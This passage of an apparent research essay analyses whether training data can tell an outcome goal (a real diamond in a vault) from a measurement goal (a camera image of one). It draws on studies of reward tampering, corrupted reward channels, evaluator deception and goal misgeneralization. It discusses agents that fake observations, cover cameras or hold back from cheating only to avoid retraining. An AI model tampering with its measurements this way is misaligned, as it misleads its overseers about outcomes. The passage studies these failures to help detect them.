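Reward functions are never fully identifiable, so another objection is that the vault is nothing special. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this non-identifiability to a 2002 result by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, and notes that machine-learning researchers later proved a counterpart. Even someone who knew an expert's policy in every state could recover the reward only up to potential shaping. Nor can anyone tell $U$ from $2U$ by observing optimal choices. People still learn rewards from behaviour, often with useful results.

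Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a way to tell when this matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, in the limit of unlimited data, and let $g(R)$ be whatever we want to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data are good enough for the purpose if

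$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of reward functions. Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer.

If the purpose is to choose a policy in the environment where the learning took place, shaping and rescaling pass this test, because neither changes which policies are optimal. The vault example fails it because, with $\varepsilon=0$, the labels satisfy $f(y)=f(m)$, but if $g$ is the choice between the honest plan and the doctored picture, $g(y)$ is the honest plan and $g(m)$ is the doctored picture.

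Skalse and colleagues find both kinds of ambiguity in several sources of data. Knowing the total reward of every trajectory possible from the starting states determines the reward function up to a restricted form of shaping and a "mask" of unreachable transitions, where the reward can take any value. Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories leave a slightly wider class of shaping and the same mask. The mask does no harm as long as those transitions remain unreachable. Skalse and colleagues say that if the agent moves to an environment with very different reachable states, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward will depend mostly on inductive bias.

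Researchers can also remove the shaping ambiguity by convention, but no convention can make up for missing discrepant cases. Kang describes the usual method in econometrics, which is to fix the reward of one action in every state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, whose cost the researcher specified in advance. The rest of the reward then follows from the expert's choice probabilities, but only where those probabilities are known. They are unknown for states that the expert never visits.

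The objection has some merit when the environment changes. The shaping terms above cancel because the agent gives up the expected value of $\psi_{t+1}$, which depends on the probability of each next state. If those probabilities change after the reward has been learned, the terms may no longer cancel. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong result of this kind for rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose the data determine only each action's average reward over its possible next states. Then, wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities, we can choose any average rewards for the actions and some reward function that fits the data perfectly will produce them.

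## What has to overlap: visited states, available choices and labels

The non-identifiability proof covers training sets in which the outcome and the measurement never differ. Adding cases where they differ helps only if the labels are based on the outcome, because labels copied from the camera count every fake as a success. An observer can sometimes learn how an agent values fakes even from a log that contains none, if the agent had the chance to plant one and didn't.

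### Discrepant inputs and the labels on them

Suppose the vault's owners repeat the regression on 1,000 new cases. In 880 of them the diamond is safe and on camera, and in 90 it is gone and the pedestal looks empty. Something blocks the lens in another 10, and the last 20 are fakes, so $\varepsilon$ is 3%. The least-squares equations are now

$$\begin{pmatrix}890&880\\880&900\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\beta_y\\ \beta_m\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sum y\,\ell\\ \sum m\,\ell\end{pmatrix},$$

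where $\ell$ is the label. The matrix has a determinant of 26,600 instead of zero, so any set of labels gives exactly one solution. If somebody opens the vault before labelling each case, then $\ell=y$, the right-hand side is $(890, 880)$ and the solution is $(1,0)$, the outcome goal. If software copies the label from the camera, then $\ell=m$, the right-hand side is $(880, 900)$ and the solution is $(0,1)$, the measurement goal.

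Positivity concerns only the matrix on the left, which is the same in both calculations. It ensures that the labels can separate the two goals, but the labels themselves determine which goal fits:

| Discrepant cases | Label follows the outcome, $y$ | Label follows the measurement, $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Both goals fit | Both goals fit |
| Present | Only the outcome goal fits | Only the measurement goal fits |

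When each label depends only on the value of the state shown, positivity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for identifying an outcome goal. The bottom right cell violates Labrecque's fourth assumption, that the records contain no measurement error. Once fakes enter the data, labels copied from the camera are wrong in only 3% of cases, but those are the only cases that could distinguish an outcome goal from a measurement goal.

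Many labelling schemes produce labels that depend partly on the outcome $y$ and partly on the measurement $m$. If inspectors catch a share $\lambda$ of each kind of camera error and otherwise trust the camera, the average label is $\lambda y+(1-\lambda)m$ in all four kinds of case. With $\lambda=0.7$, a fake gets a fitted value of 0.3 and a blocked lens gets 0.7. With a larger sample, the estimate of this average becomes more precise, but the average doesn't move closer to $y$.

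A dataset can also contain discrepant cases and labels that follow the outcome, but never both together. Perhaps inspectors check 200 of the cases by day, when nobody plants fakes or blocks the lens, while the camera labels the 800 night-time cases, including all 30 discrepant ones. The measurement goal then fits every label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a version of positivity for labellers who differ from one another, which requires every item to have a positive probability of appearing for each type of labeller. Here the inspectors are the type that matters, and they have no chance of seeing a fake. (The measurement-tampering datasets described later recreate this split on purpose.)

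Good labels can't make up for missing states either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot trajectories, labeled using a known true reward. In a task where a robot arm feeds a patient, the learned reward predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. Most training trajectories had approached the mouth from the front, where the signed gap between spoon and mouth predicts the labels as well as the distance does. The model learned the signed gap, which keeps improving as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. In an itch-scratching task, the learned reward was 92.8% accurate, but the robot trained on it succeeded 1.3% of the time, against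 97% with the true reward.

The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training set, so they had the same gap in coverage and could not reveal the error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later cited these experiments among the evidence against relying on whatever preference data is available, and recommended targeted interventions when collecting it.

### Labels that come from the camera

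An agent that explores widely may meet many discrepant cases and learn only that fakes earn reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid on which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view. It gets the highest reward by adding four fakes and then walking to the goal area. Every visit to the goal area with fakes in view produces a discrepant case whose label follows the measurement.

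Could a clever learner work out that some of its labels are wrong? Without further assumptions it can't, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove. In their model each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent receives $C_s(R(s))$, where $C_s$ is an unknown function that may corrupt the reward. For every such world there is an opposite one, with

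$$R'(s)=1-R(s),\qquad C'_s(x)=C_s(1-x).$$

The agent receives the same rewards in both worlds, because $C'_s(R'(s))=C_s(R(s))$. But a policy that collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in one world collects $t-G$ in the other. So if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, where regret is the shortfall against an agent that knows the truth.

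They illustrate this with a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Visiting both places more often does not help, because the theorem holds however large $t$ is.

As they acknowledge, the theorem is not surprising, since it allows the received rewards to be unrelated to the true ones. A designer can usually rule out some of these cases. They therefore also assume that certain states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. They show that even then, an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to allow for corruption may suffer nearly the maximum regret.

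A more promising remedy is to get labels for fakes from a source that the fakes cannot affect. For example, people can give feedback on hypothetical states, so that their feedback on a taped-over camera does not depend on what that camera shows. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse another proposal, which is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the state. In their grid, the agent's view is accurate at first, so it can keep track of the real diamonds after taping on fakes, and a reward function based on those beliefs could reward only the real ones. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, which is much the same problem that Christiano and colleagues' reporter was meant to solve.

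### Labellers who are unsure what they are seeing

Human labellers may suspect that the camera is wrong, so their labels don't always match what it shows. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model people who see only part of what happened and judge by what they believe about the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback is guaranteed to produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both. They also show that if designers know what the labellers could see and account for it, the feedback sometimes determines the value of every trajectory up to an additive constant, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity cannot be removed.

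Both results can occur in the vault. Let the label be the expected value of the state given the labeller's beliefs, and let a labeller who sees a diamond on the screen always be 98% sure that it is real. If the label is 0.98, the designers know only that

$$0.98\,U(1,1)+0.02\,U(0,1)=0.98.$$

The outcome goal satisfies this equation, but so does a measurement goal that assigns 0.98 to any picture of a diamond.

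Now let a guard sometimes report a disturbance, which lowers the labeller's confidence in the same picture to 50% and the label to 0.5. This gives a second equation,

$$0.5\,U(1,1)+0.5\,U(0,1)=0.5,$$

and the only solution to the pair is $U(1,1)=1$ and $U(0,1)=0$. The value of a fake is now identifiable, even if all the guard's alarms were false and the training set contains no fakes. The earlier proof does not apply because it assumed that labels depend only on the values of the states shown, and these labels also depend on the value of a state that the labeller merely suspects.

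However, the designers have identified only the labeller's utility function. A system trained on the same labels might come to value the labeller's confidence, which is 0.98 or 0.5 in exactly the same cases. The system would then still have a measurement goal, though with a better measurement.

### Options that an agent declines

An agent's choices can reveal how it values states that it never enters. Let success be worth 1 to an agent that guards the diamond. It can do the work honestly at a cost of 0.4, or it can let the diamond go and cover the camera with a picture of it at a cost of 0.1:

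| Option | $y$ | $m$ | Cost | Score with the outcome goal | Score with the measurement goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Covering the camera | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

An agent with the measurement goal would cover the camera. If the agent works honestly instead, an observer who knows the costs can reject that goal, even though every state in the log has a real diamond that also shows on camera. Positivity requires a comparison between cases with the same camera reading and different outcomes. Here, that comparison is between the agent's two options, not between the states it visits.

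To see how much a refusal reveals, let the agent's utility be $\alpha y+\beta m$ minus the cost. Preferring honest work means that

$$\alpha+\beta-0.4\;\ge\;\beta-0.1,$$

so $\alpha\ge 0.3$. The value of the picture, $\beta$, cancels. The refusal therefore sets a minimum for how much the agent values the diamond, but no maximum for how much it values the picture. If honest work cost 0.9 and the agent still refused to cover the camera, the minimum would rise to 0.8.

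Refusing to plant a fake also doesn't show how the agent values a blocked lens. An agent that wants a diamond to be both real and visible on camera, with $U=y\,m$, would make all the same choices.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term "experimental unidentifiability" for ambiguity that remains because one environment was not enough to distinguish between reward functions, and notes that a second environment can remove some of it. If the agent could only work or do nothing, choosing to work would show that $\alpha+\beta\ge 0.4$, which is true of both goals. Giving it a way to cover the camera amounts to a second experiment. However, no experiment of this kind can rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything, because such an agent may behave in any way.

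### When a refusal is weak evidence

The argument assumes that the agent knew it could cover the camera. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that it knew. An agent with the measurement goal would then still leave the camera uncovered 20% of the time, so seeing this happen once shifts the odds towards the outcome goal by a factor of only five. If the agent never learns that it can cover the camera, a hundred more such observations add no evidence.

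The agent must also be able to carry out the plan and expect it to work. If covering the camera succeeds with probability $p$, an agent with the measurement goal compares $p-0.1$ with 0.6 and tries it only if $p$ is above 0.7. An agent too clumsy to reach that threshold will leave the camera uncovered with either goal, so its good record gives little reassurance about a more capable successor.

Penalties cause a similar confusion. An expected penalty of more than 0.3 makes covering the camera worse than honest work, even for an agent that cares only about the picture. An observer who overlooks the penalty will conclude that the agent values the diamond. This applies both to an agent that expects its owners to retrain it if they see it cheat and to one whose earlier training punished this trick. The second agent may have learned an aversion to covering cameras but still be willing to doctor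 the recording.

### Reachability in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an agent that is less consistent than the one above. An entropy-regularised agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action including everything expected to follow, and $\lambda$ now stands for the weight on variety. Every available action has a positive probability. With $\lambda=0.1$, an agent with the measurement goal covers the camera about 95% of the time, and one with the outcome goal does so about once in 1,100 choices. A single refusal favours the outcome goal by about 21 to 1.

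With enough data, choice frequencies reveal more than a minimum. Taking logarithms, as Kang does to recover values from choices, gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{work}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{cover}\mid s)}=Q(s,\text{work})-Q(s,\text{cover}).$$

For the agent with the outcome goal, the right-hand side is 0.7. Adding back the 0.3 difference in cost gives 1, so a real diamond is worth 1 more to it than a fake. For the other agent, the same calculation gives $-0.3+0.3=0$. The observer has to know $\lambda$ and the costs, and has to watch long enough to estimate the frequency of a choice that may occur once in 1,100 times. Because $Q$ includes later consequences, an unnoticed penalty would distort this estimate too.

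Such an agent sometimes enters discrepant states, so they are in the support of its behaviour even if a short log contains none. The example is therefore consistent with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's null-set theorem. For a perfect optimiser, by contrast, a reachable state may have probability zero because the agent avoids it.

Entropy regularisation thus ensures positivity for actions, but not for states. If the camera sits behind sealed glass, none of the agent's actions can cover it, and the reward for a covered camera falls under the "mask" of unreachable transitions that Skalse and colleagues describe.

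Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid this problem with an accessibility condition, which requires that some sequence of actions lead from any state to any other with positive probability. This is a strong condition for the vault, because there must be a way to reach a doctored picture and a way back. If nobody can recover the diamond once it is gone, the condition fails.

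Even full access does not determine the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the agent's behaviour gives only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, or four for a vault with four states and two actions in each. They correspond to the shaping ambiguity discussed earlier. Cao and colleagues show that observing choices under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reduce this ambiguity to a single constant.

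### Fitting a goal and inferring one

Refusals can help an observer tell the two goals apart without giving the training process any information to distinguish them. In the example above, a reinforcement learner that works honestly receives a net reward of 0.6 under either goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the action taken does not reveal what reward the other action would have produced. The observer can compare the two options because they know the costs and what each option would do to the diamond and the picture.

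The training process receives a discrepant case only if the agent tries covering the camera, and the reward then depends on the source of the label. If the label comes from the camera, the net reward is 0.9 and training encourages the agent to cover the camera again, whereas a label from somebody who opened the vault gives a net reward of −0.1.

The roles of learner and observer are easy to confuse in inverse reinforcement learning, because the learning algorithm observes the human expert. If a human guard had many chances to cover the camera and never did, the algorithm may correctly infer that the guard cares about the diamond. This does not show that a network trained on the inferred reward will care about the diamond too. Someone has to observe the network to find that out, and leaving the camera uncovered counts as evidence only if the network had similar chances to cover it.

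The same applies to Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set, which contains the goals that fit a trained agent's behaviour in training. The measurement goal stays in the set unless the agent had the chance to cover the camera but worked honestly instead.

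## How many discrepant cases are enough

Suppose that a small share $\varepsilon$ of the training cases is discrepant, and that somebody opens the vault before labelling each case, so that the labels follow the outcome. The goal behind the labels is then identifiable, and the amount of data needed to identify it depends mainly on $n\varepsilon$, the average number of discrepant cases in a sample of $n$. A handful of discrepant cases is often enough for a statistician to tell an outcome goal from a measurement goal. But training on the same data may still produce a system with a measurement goal, because getting a few discrepant cases wrong adds very little to the average loss.

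### Choosing between two goals

Let the labels come from either $U=y$ or $U=m$, with equal prior probability. If the labels are perfect, ordinary cases get the same label under both goals, but a single discrepant case decides the matter. A test can go wrong only if the sample contains no discrepant case, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The test then has to guess, so its error probability is

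$$\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Setting this equal to a tolerable error $\delta$ gives $n=\ln(2\delta)/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or roughly $\ln(1/(2\delta))/\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, reducing the error to 5% takes about 2,300 cases, of which 2.3 are discrepant on average. Because the error falls exponentially, about 13,100 cases would reduce it to one in a million.

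Raters make mistakes, so suppose they flip 10% of the labels at random. One discrepant case no longer settles anything. With equal priors, the best possible test has an error of half the overlap between the two distributions of datasets $D$, and since $\min(a,b)\le\sqrt{ab}$,

$$\tfrac12\sum_D \min\{P_y(D),P_m(D)\}\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_D\sqrt{P_y(D)\,P_m(D)}\;=\;\tfrac12B^n.$$

Here $B$ is the same sum of square roots for a single case, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient. The last step holds because the cases are independent. An ordinary case contributes 1 to the coefficient, as its label has the same distribution under both goals. A discrepant case contributes $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.6$. So $B=(1-\varepsilon)+0.6\,\varepsilon=1-0.4\,\varepsilon$, and the error is at most

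$$\tfrac12(1-0.4\,\varepsilon)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ this reaches 5% at about 5,800 cases. The bound is cautious. A direct calculation for the best test, a majority vote among the discrepant labels, puts the figure at about 3,800. The same bound gives the following sample sizes for an error of 5%, with the exact formula in the first row:

| Share of labels flipped | $\varepsilon=1\%$ | $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ | $\varepsilon=0.01\%$ |
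|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 580 | 5,800 | 58,000 |
| 40% | 11,400 | 114,000 | 1,140,000 |

These figures depend on the flips being independent, so they don't apply if a good fake fools every rater who looks at it.

Distinguishing the two goals takes more comparisons than reward labels. A random pair of cases includes a discrepant one with probability about $2\varepsilon$, nearly always alongside an ordinary one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller shown a fake diamond and a real one that shows on camera prefers the real one with probability 73% under the outcome goal and 50% under the measurement goal, so the pair contributes $\sqrt{0.73\times0.5}+\sqrt{0.27\times0.5}\approx0.971$ to the coefficient. The other ordinary-discrepant pairs contribute the same. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound requires about 40,000 comparisons for an error of 5%.

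### Estimating a mixture

A system's designers may also want to detect mixtures such as $\tfrac12y+\tfrac12m$, which the two-goal test leaves out. Return to the linear reward and add noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels. With $S=\beta_y+\beta_m$ and $D=\beta_y-\beta_m$,

$$r=\beta_y\,y+\beta_m\,m+\text{noise}=S\,\frac{y+m}{2}+D\,\frac{y-m}{2}+\text{noise}.$$

The outcome goal has $D=1$ and the measurement goal has $D=-1$. The variable that multiplies $D$ is zero in every ordinary case, ½ for a blocked lens and −½ for a fake. If the two kinds of discrepancy are equally common, the products of the two variables sum to zero, so least squares estimates $D$ as if it were the only coefficient. Its variance is the noise variance divided by the sum of squares of its variable:

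$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon\times\tfrac14}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the standard error of $\hat D$ (the typical size of its estimation error) is 0.2 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 2 at $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The two pure goals are 2 apart, which is ten standard errors at the higher discrepancy rate and one at the lower. At the lower rate, if the noise is normally distributed, picking a goal by the sign of $\hat D$ gives the wrong answer 31% of the time. The standard error of $S$, however, is about 0.01 at either rate if about 9,000 of the cases show a real diamond.

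The formula is not sensitive to the assumption of an equal split. The earlier sample of 1,000 cases had ten blocked lenses and twenty fakes. Its exact variance is $0.1335\,\sigma^2$, and the formula gives $0.1333\,\sigma^2$.

A known result for comparisons has the same dependence on $n\varepsilon$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider a reward that is linear in $d$ features and estimate its coefficients by maximum likelihood. If $v$ is the error in the estimated coefficients, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

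$$\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma\,v}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ is built from the differences in features between the two items in each comparison. The left-hand side measures how far the error changes the predictions on the training comparisons, so the bound is loose in directions that rarely vary. For random pairs from the vault and an error $v=t\,(1,-1)$, which moves weight between the outcome and the measurement, $v^{\top}\Sigma v$ is about $2\varepsilon t^2$. The bound on $t$ is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$.

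### Inverse weights

In causal inference, the same problem appears as large weights. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, with a diamond on screen in 90% of cases, one in 1,800 of those cases is a fake. Inverse probability weighting makes each labelled fake stand for 1,800 cases. A sample of 10,000 would contain about five fakes, and one wrong label among them would move the estimated value of a fake by a fifth.

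D'Amour and colleagues quote the standard lower limit on the variance of well-behaved estimators that make no assumptions about the form of the response. For the average worth of the diamond, $\tau$, it is

$$\frac1n\,E\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{\Pr(y=1\mid m)}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\Pr(y=0\mid m)}+(\tau(m)-\tau)^2\right],$$

where $\tau(m)=U(1,m)-U(0,m)$. When 90% of cases show a diamond and the two kinds of discrepancy are equally common, this is about $1.64\,\sigma^2/(n\varepsilon)$. The linear regression estimates the same quantity, $\beta_y$, with a variance of only about $\sigma^2/(n\varepsilon)$. It does better because it assumes that the diamond is worth the same at both camera readings, which is false for an owner who wants a diamond that is both real and on camera. D'Amour and colleagues make the general point that assumptions about the response can substitute for some of the overlap.

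### Slower convergence under weak overlap

With a fixed $\varepsilon$, quadrupling the data halves the standard error, as in most of statistics. The small discrepancy rate makes the standard error larger by a constant factor but doesn't change how quickly it shrinks with more data. *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation* (Khan and Tamer, 2010) showed that it can shrink more slowly if identification requires arbitrarily large weights. No estimator then achieves the usual rate without stronger conditions on the overlap.

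Convergence is slower if the discrepancy rate falls as the dataset grows, perhaps because the owners keep improving the camera while they collect footage. If $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, the standard error of $\hat D$ is $2\sigma n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes sixteen times as much data. If $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, the expected number of discrepant cases stays constant, so the precision doesn't improve. Hong, Leung and Li (2018), in *Inference on Finite Population Treatment Effects Under Limited Overlap*, study randomised experiments in which the probability of treatment shrinks as the sample grows. Convergence is slower the faster the probability shrinks, but under their conditions the usual standard-error formulas remain valid in large samples. They conclude that when the probability of treatment is small, standard methods can do badly in small samples but quite well in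 large ones.

The probability can also vary between cases and come arbitrarily close to zero, as when some vaults attract forgers far more often than others. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, describes such a population by a number $\gamma_0>1$, where the share of cases with a treatment probability below $\pi$ is at most proportional to $\pi^{\gamma_0-1}$. If $\gamma_0$ is above 2, the inverse weights have finite variance and an estimator can achieve the usual rate. If it is below 2, their variance can be infinite, and no estimator achieves the usual rate across all such populations.

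A common response is to discard every case with an estimated probability below 10% or above 90%. For the vaults, that would mean learning the value of a fake only where fakes are common. Dorn instead caps the weights at a limit that loosens as the sample grows, and adds a regression model of the response to remove most of the bias from capping. Ordinary confidence intervals then remain valid if the analyst can estimate the probabilities and the response accurately enough, though convergence can be as slow as $n^{-1/4}$. In a well-known dataset on right heart catheterisation, the 10% rule discards 18% of the patients. Keeping them raises the estimated increase in mortality from 5.8 to 6.1 percentage points, and the standard error only from 1.7 to 1.8. The patients had been treated often enough for this to work, which is much easier than working with one fake in 1,800 cases.

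Extra sensors also weaken the overlap, as extra covariates do in medicine. A system could come to value any combination of the recorded readings, so each combination must occur with both safe and missing diamonds. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the best possible prediction of treatment from the covariates is right with probability $a$, the share of cases with a treatment probability between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at most $(1-a)/\eta$. If twenty sensors together predict the outcome with 99.9% accuracy, at most 10% of cases can have a probability of a safe diamond between 1% and 99%, and at most 2% between 5% and 95%. Better sensors make a measurement goal less dangerous in ordinary conditions, but harder to distinguish from an outcome goal.

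### The threshold in training

So far the calculations concern what a statistician could infer from the labels. Training usually minimises an average loss, often with a penalty or some other bias towards simple solutions. Let $L$ be the loss that a system with the measurement goal suffers on each discrepant case, and suppose it does as well as a system with the outcome goal on all the others. Its average loss is then higher by only $\varepsilon L$. If the penalty on the outcome goal is higher by $\Delta$, the measurement goal has the lower total whenever

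$$\varepsilon L<\Delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

The threshold does not depend on the sample size $n$. With $L=1$ and $\Delta=0.002$, it is a discrepancy rate of 0.2%. Suppose we have 10,000 perfectly labelled cases and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$. A test between the two goals would be wrong in about 2 of every 100,000 such samples. Yet choosing the measurement goal adds 0.001 to the loss and lowers the penalty by 0.002, so minimising the total selects it, and would still do so with a million cases in the same proportions.

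A few discrepant cases can outweigh a strong Bayesian prior if the prior is fixed. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the measurement goal and raters flip 10% of the labels. Each discrepant label multiplies or divides the odds by 9, shifting their logarithm towards the truth by $0.8\ln 9\approx1.76$ on average. About four discrepant cases therefore cancel the initial $\ln 1{,}000\approx6.9$. By contrast, a penalty added to the average loss is equivalent to a prior that grows stronger with each new case, so the evidence never outweighs it, however many cases are added.

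The switch need not be sudden. Recall the ridge regression in which the software records a visible diamond as 10, so that a small coefficient $c_m=\beta_m/10$ is enough to value the picture fully. Let the penalty be $\rho\,(\beta_y^2+c_m^2)$, with $\rho$ small enough that $\beta_y+\beta_m$ stays close to 1. Both kinds of discrepant case then have a prediction error of size $\beta_m$, so training minimises approximately

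$$\varepsilon\beta_m^2+\rho\left[(1-\beta_m)^2+\frac{\beta_m^2}{100}\right],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \beta_m=\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon+1.01\,\rho}.$$

For $\rho=0.001$, the weight on the picture is 0.09 at $\varepsilon=1\%$, 0.50 at 0.1% and 0.90 at 0.01%. Fakes shift the system towards the outcome, but they have less effect when they are rarer.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* derives a related threshold without any penalty, from the fact that training stops short of a perfect score. In its running example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which heading for the corner can make the mouse miss the cheese, and let scores range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so if training accepts any policy within $\tau$ of the best score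 and $\alpha\le\tau$, it may accept this one. If 90% of levels after deployment separate the two goals in this way, and heading for the corner loses more than half the maximum score in each, the mouse's average shortfall exceeds 0.45. The theorem shows only that such a policy meets the training criterion, and whether training finds it depends on the inductive bias.

### Memorised exceptions

The threshold assumes that a system with the wrong goal gets discrepant cases wrong. A large network can avoid even that small loss by memorising each known fake as an exception, while still judging new cases by the camera. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed this possibility in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using linear classifiers with many irrelevant inputs that let them recognise individual training cases. The classifier can rely on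 a "core" feature, which tracks the true label noisily, or on a "spurious" feature, which is less noisy but indicates the wrong label in a minority of cases.

A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the minority cases. One that uses the core feature has to memorise the cases where noise makes that feature misleading, which are a constant fraction of the whole dataset. Sagawa and colleagues show that some spurious classifier has coefficients with squared size at most $\gamma_1^2+\gamma_2 n_{\min}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, while every core classifier has squared size at least $\gamma_3 n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority cases and the $\gamma$s are constants. For large $n$, some spurious classifier therefore has smaller coefficients than any core one if $n_{\min}/n$ is below about $\gamma_3/\gamma_2$. Training without a penalty converges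 to the solution with the smallest coefficients, so below this threshold it does not converge to a core classifier. As with the penalty, the threshold is on the discrepancy rate, so more data with the same rate does not help.

Their main theorem applies when the minority contains at least 100 cases but makes up at most one in 2,001 of the total, the spurious feature is clean enough, and there are enough irrelevant inputs. With high probability, the classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of new cases in its worst group, although it fits every training case. The vault's owners could easily tell which goal the labels follow from a hundred correctly labelled discrepant cases. But a network has to infer the outcome from its inputs, and if the evidence for a real diamond is fainter than the picture on the screen, memorising a hundred exceptions may be easier than learning to detect the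 diamond.

### Reweighting, oversampling and new cases

The usual remedy is to count each discrepant case $w$ times in the loss. This multiplies the extra loss of the measurement goal by $w$, so the threshold falls from $\Delta/L$ to $\Delta/(wL)$. In the example above, $w=100$ lowers it from 0.2% to 0.002%. In the ridge regression at $\varepsilon=0.01\%$, the same weight reduces $\beta_m$ from 0.90 to 0.09.

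Reweighting the discrepant cases adds no information about $D$. The estimate of $D$ comes entirely from these cases, and a common weight on all of them cancels out, so the estimate's variance is still $4\sigma^2/(n\varepsilon)$. Oversampling, which copies discrepant cases instead of weighting them, has the same effect on the average loss. But if someone copies each of ten cases until there are 1,000 and counts the copies as new data, the standard error will look ten times smaller than it is. Any wrong label among the ten is also copied.

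Reweighting may not even affect training if the network can memorise. Sagawa and colleagues show that in their linear setting, it does not change the solution that training converges to, because the classifier fits every training case whatever the weights. Discarding ordinary cases works better, since it reduces the number that a core classifier would have to memorise. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. With reweighting, the worst group's error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for the largest. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. For the vault, discarding ordinary cases would lose little information about $D$, because they contain almost none.

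All these methods require somebody to know which cases are discrepant. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* avoids this requirement by having an adversary choose the training levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, for example, the adversary moves the cheese to where ignoring it lowers the score. A policy whose worst-case shortfall is within $\tau$ of the smallest achievable then falls at most $\tau$ short of the best possible score on average after deployment, for any mixture of the same levels. This guarantee assumes an ideal adversary and is looser with a weaker one. It also assumes that the reward follows the true goal even in rare levels, so somebody still has to check the true outcome in those levels.

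Collecting new discrepant cases improves both the evidence and the training signal. If the owners stage fakes and blocked lenses in 10% of cases and label them perfectly, 22 cases are enough for an error of 5%, compared with 2,300 at $\varepsilon=0.1\%$. When $\varepsilon=0$, reweighting has no effect because discrepant cases contribute zero loss, and oversampling has no discrepant cases to copy.

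## Experiments that vary the share of discrepant cases

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how strongly training favours a measurement goal, which nobody can calculate for a real network. But researchers can observe the effect by training the same kind of network several times and changing only the discrepant cases. Some experiments change how common these cases are, and others change how varied they are or whether they have labels.

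### Random coins in CoinRun

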